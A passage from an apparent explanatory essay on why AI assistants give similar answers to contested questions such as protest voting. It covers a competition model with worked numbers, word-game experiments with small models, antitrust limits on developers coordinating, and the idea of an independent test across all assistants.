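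All these results concern yes-or-no decisions with a correct answer, and the researchers leave text generation to future work. The theory supports the general idea that independent data are worth obtaining, even if using them reduces accuracy somewhat. But it has little bearing on why assistants omit the protest vote. Missing data are probably not the reason, since the protest vote certainly appears somewhere on the web.

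### Who gains from being different

Competition might produce variety without any rule. Raghavan illustrates this with two people who use the same AI tool and can each produce one of two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2. If both produce the same kind, they share its value. Without competition, both would always choose the first kind, for a total value of 3.0. With competition, each does best by choosing it 80% of the time, which raises the total to 3.6. The best achievable total is 3.8, when each chooses it 60% of the time. Raghavan proves that in this model competition always yields at least half of the best achievable value.

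Developers of unusual tools can benefit for the same reason. In Raghavan's Scattergories experiments, without competitors, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 did so 68% of the time. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because its valid answers were more varied. Raghavan concludes that a developer can gain by filling a niche that existing tools leave open, even if most users would prefer something else. However, the experiments used small models and a word game in which players score less when they give the same answer.

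People who ask about contested questions face no such penalty, but a company could still find a niche if tastes differ. In the earlier ratings example, 60 of 100 people preferred answer A and 40 preferred answer B, the one about protest votes and rewards. If two companies both offer A, each has 50 users, and a company that switched to B would have only 40. If three companies offer A, each has about 33, so one of them would gain users by switching to B.

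The most hopeful case for leaving the range of views to the market depends on two doubtful assumptions. People would have to choose an assistant for its answers to contested questions, though many choose one for its price or its skill at coding. They would also have to know which answers they prefer before reading them.

Much of the benefit of an assistant being different also goes to people who don't use it. If one assistant tells its users about the protest vote, they may mention it to friends who use another company's product. The first assistant's developer bears all the drawbacks, which may include longer answers, complaints of bias and a lower score on a two-sided neutrality test, so each company can reasonably prefer that another one be different. A large buyer could change this. For example, a government agency that already pays for three assistants could also pay for variety in their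 combined answers.

Developers could also agree to give their assistants different views, but competition law makes that risky. American courts treat agreements between competitors to divide up customers or territories as illegal regardless of their effect, and an agreement that one company would serve conservatives and another progressives could look much the same. Sharing plans for future models could also create legal problems, since it might help companies avoid competing on other features. It is uncertain whether a narrow agreement to preserve a range of views would be lawful, and the answer may differ between countries.

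An independent test of all the assistants together avoids most of this difficulty. The tester needs only public answers and some usage totals, and can publish the results for everyone at once. Each company then decides on its own how to respond. If the results showed that every assistant left out the protest vote, all the companies might add it, which would be fine for explanations. But when an assistant can give only one recommendation, the companies might all switch to the same neglected option, and the tester would have to run the test again.
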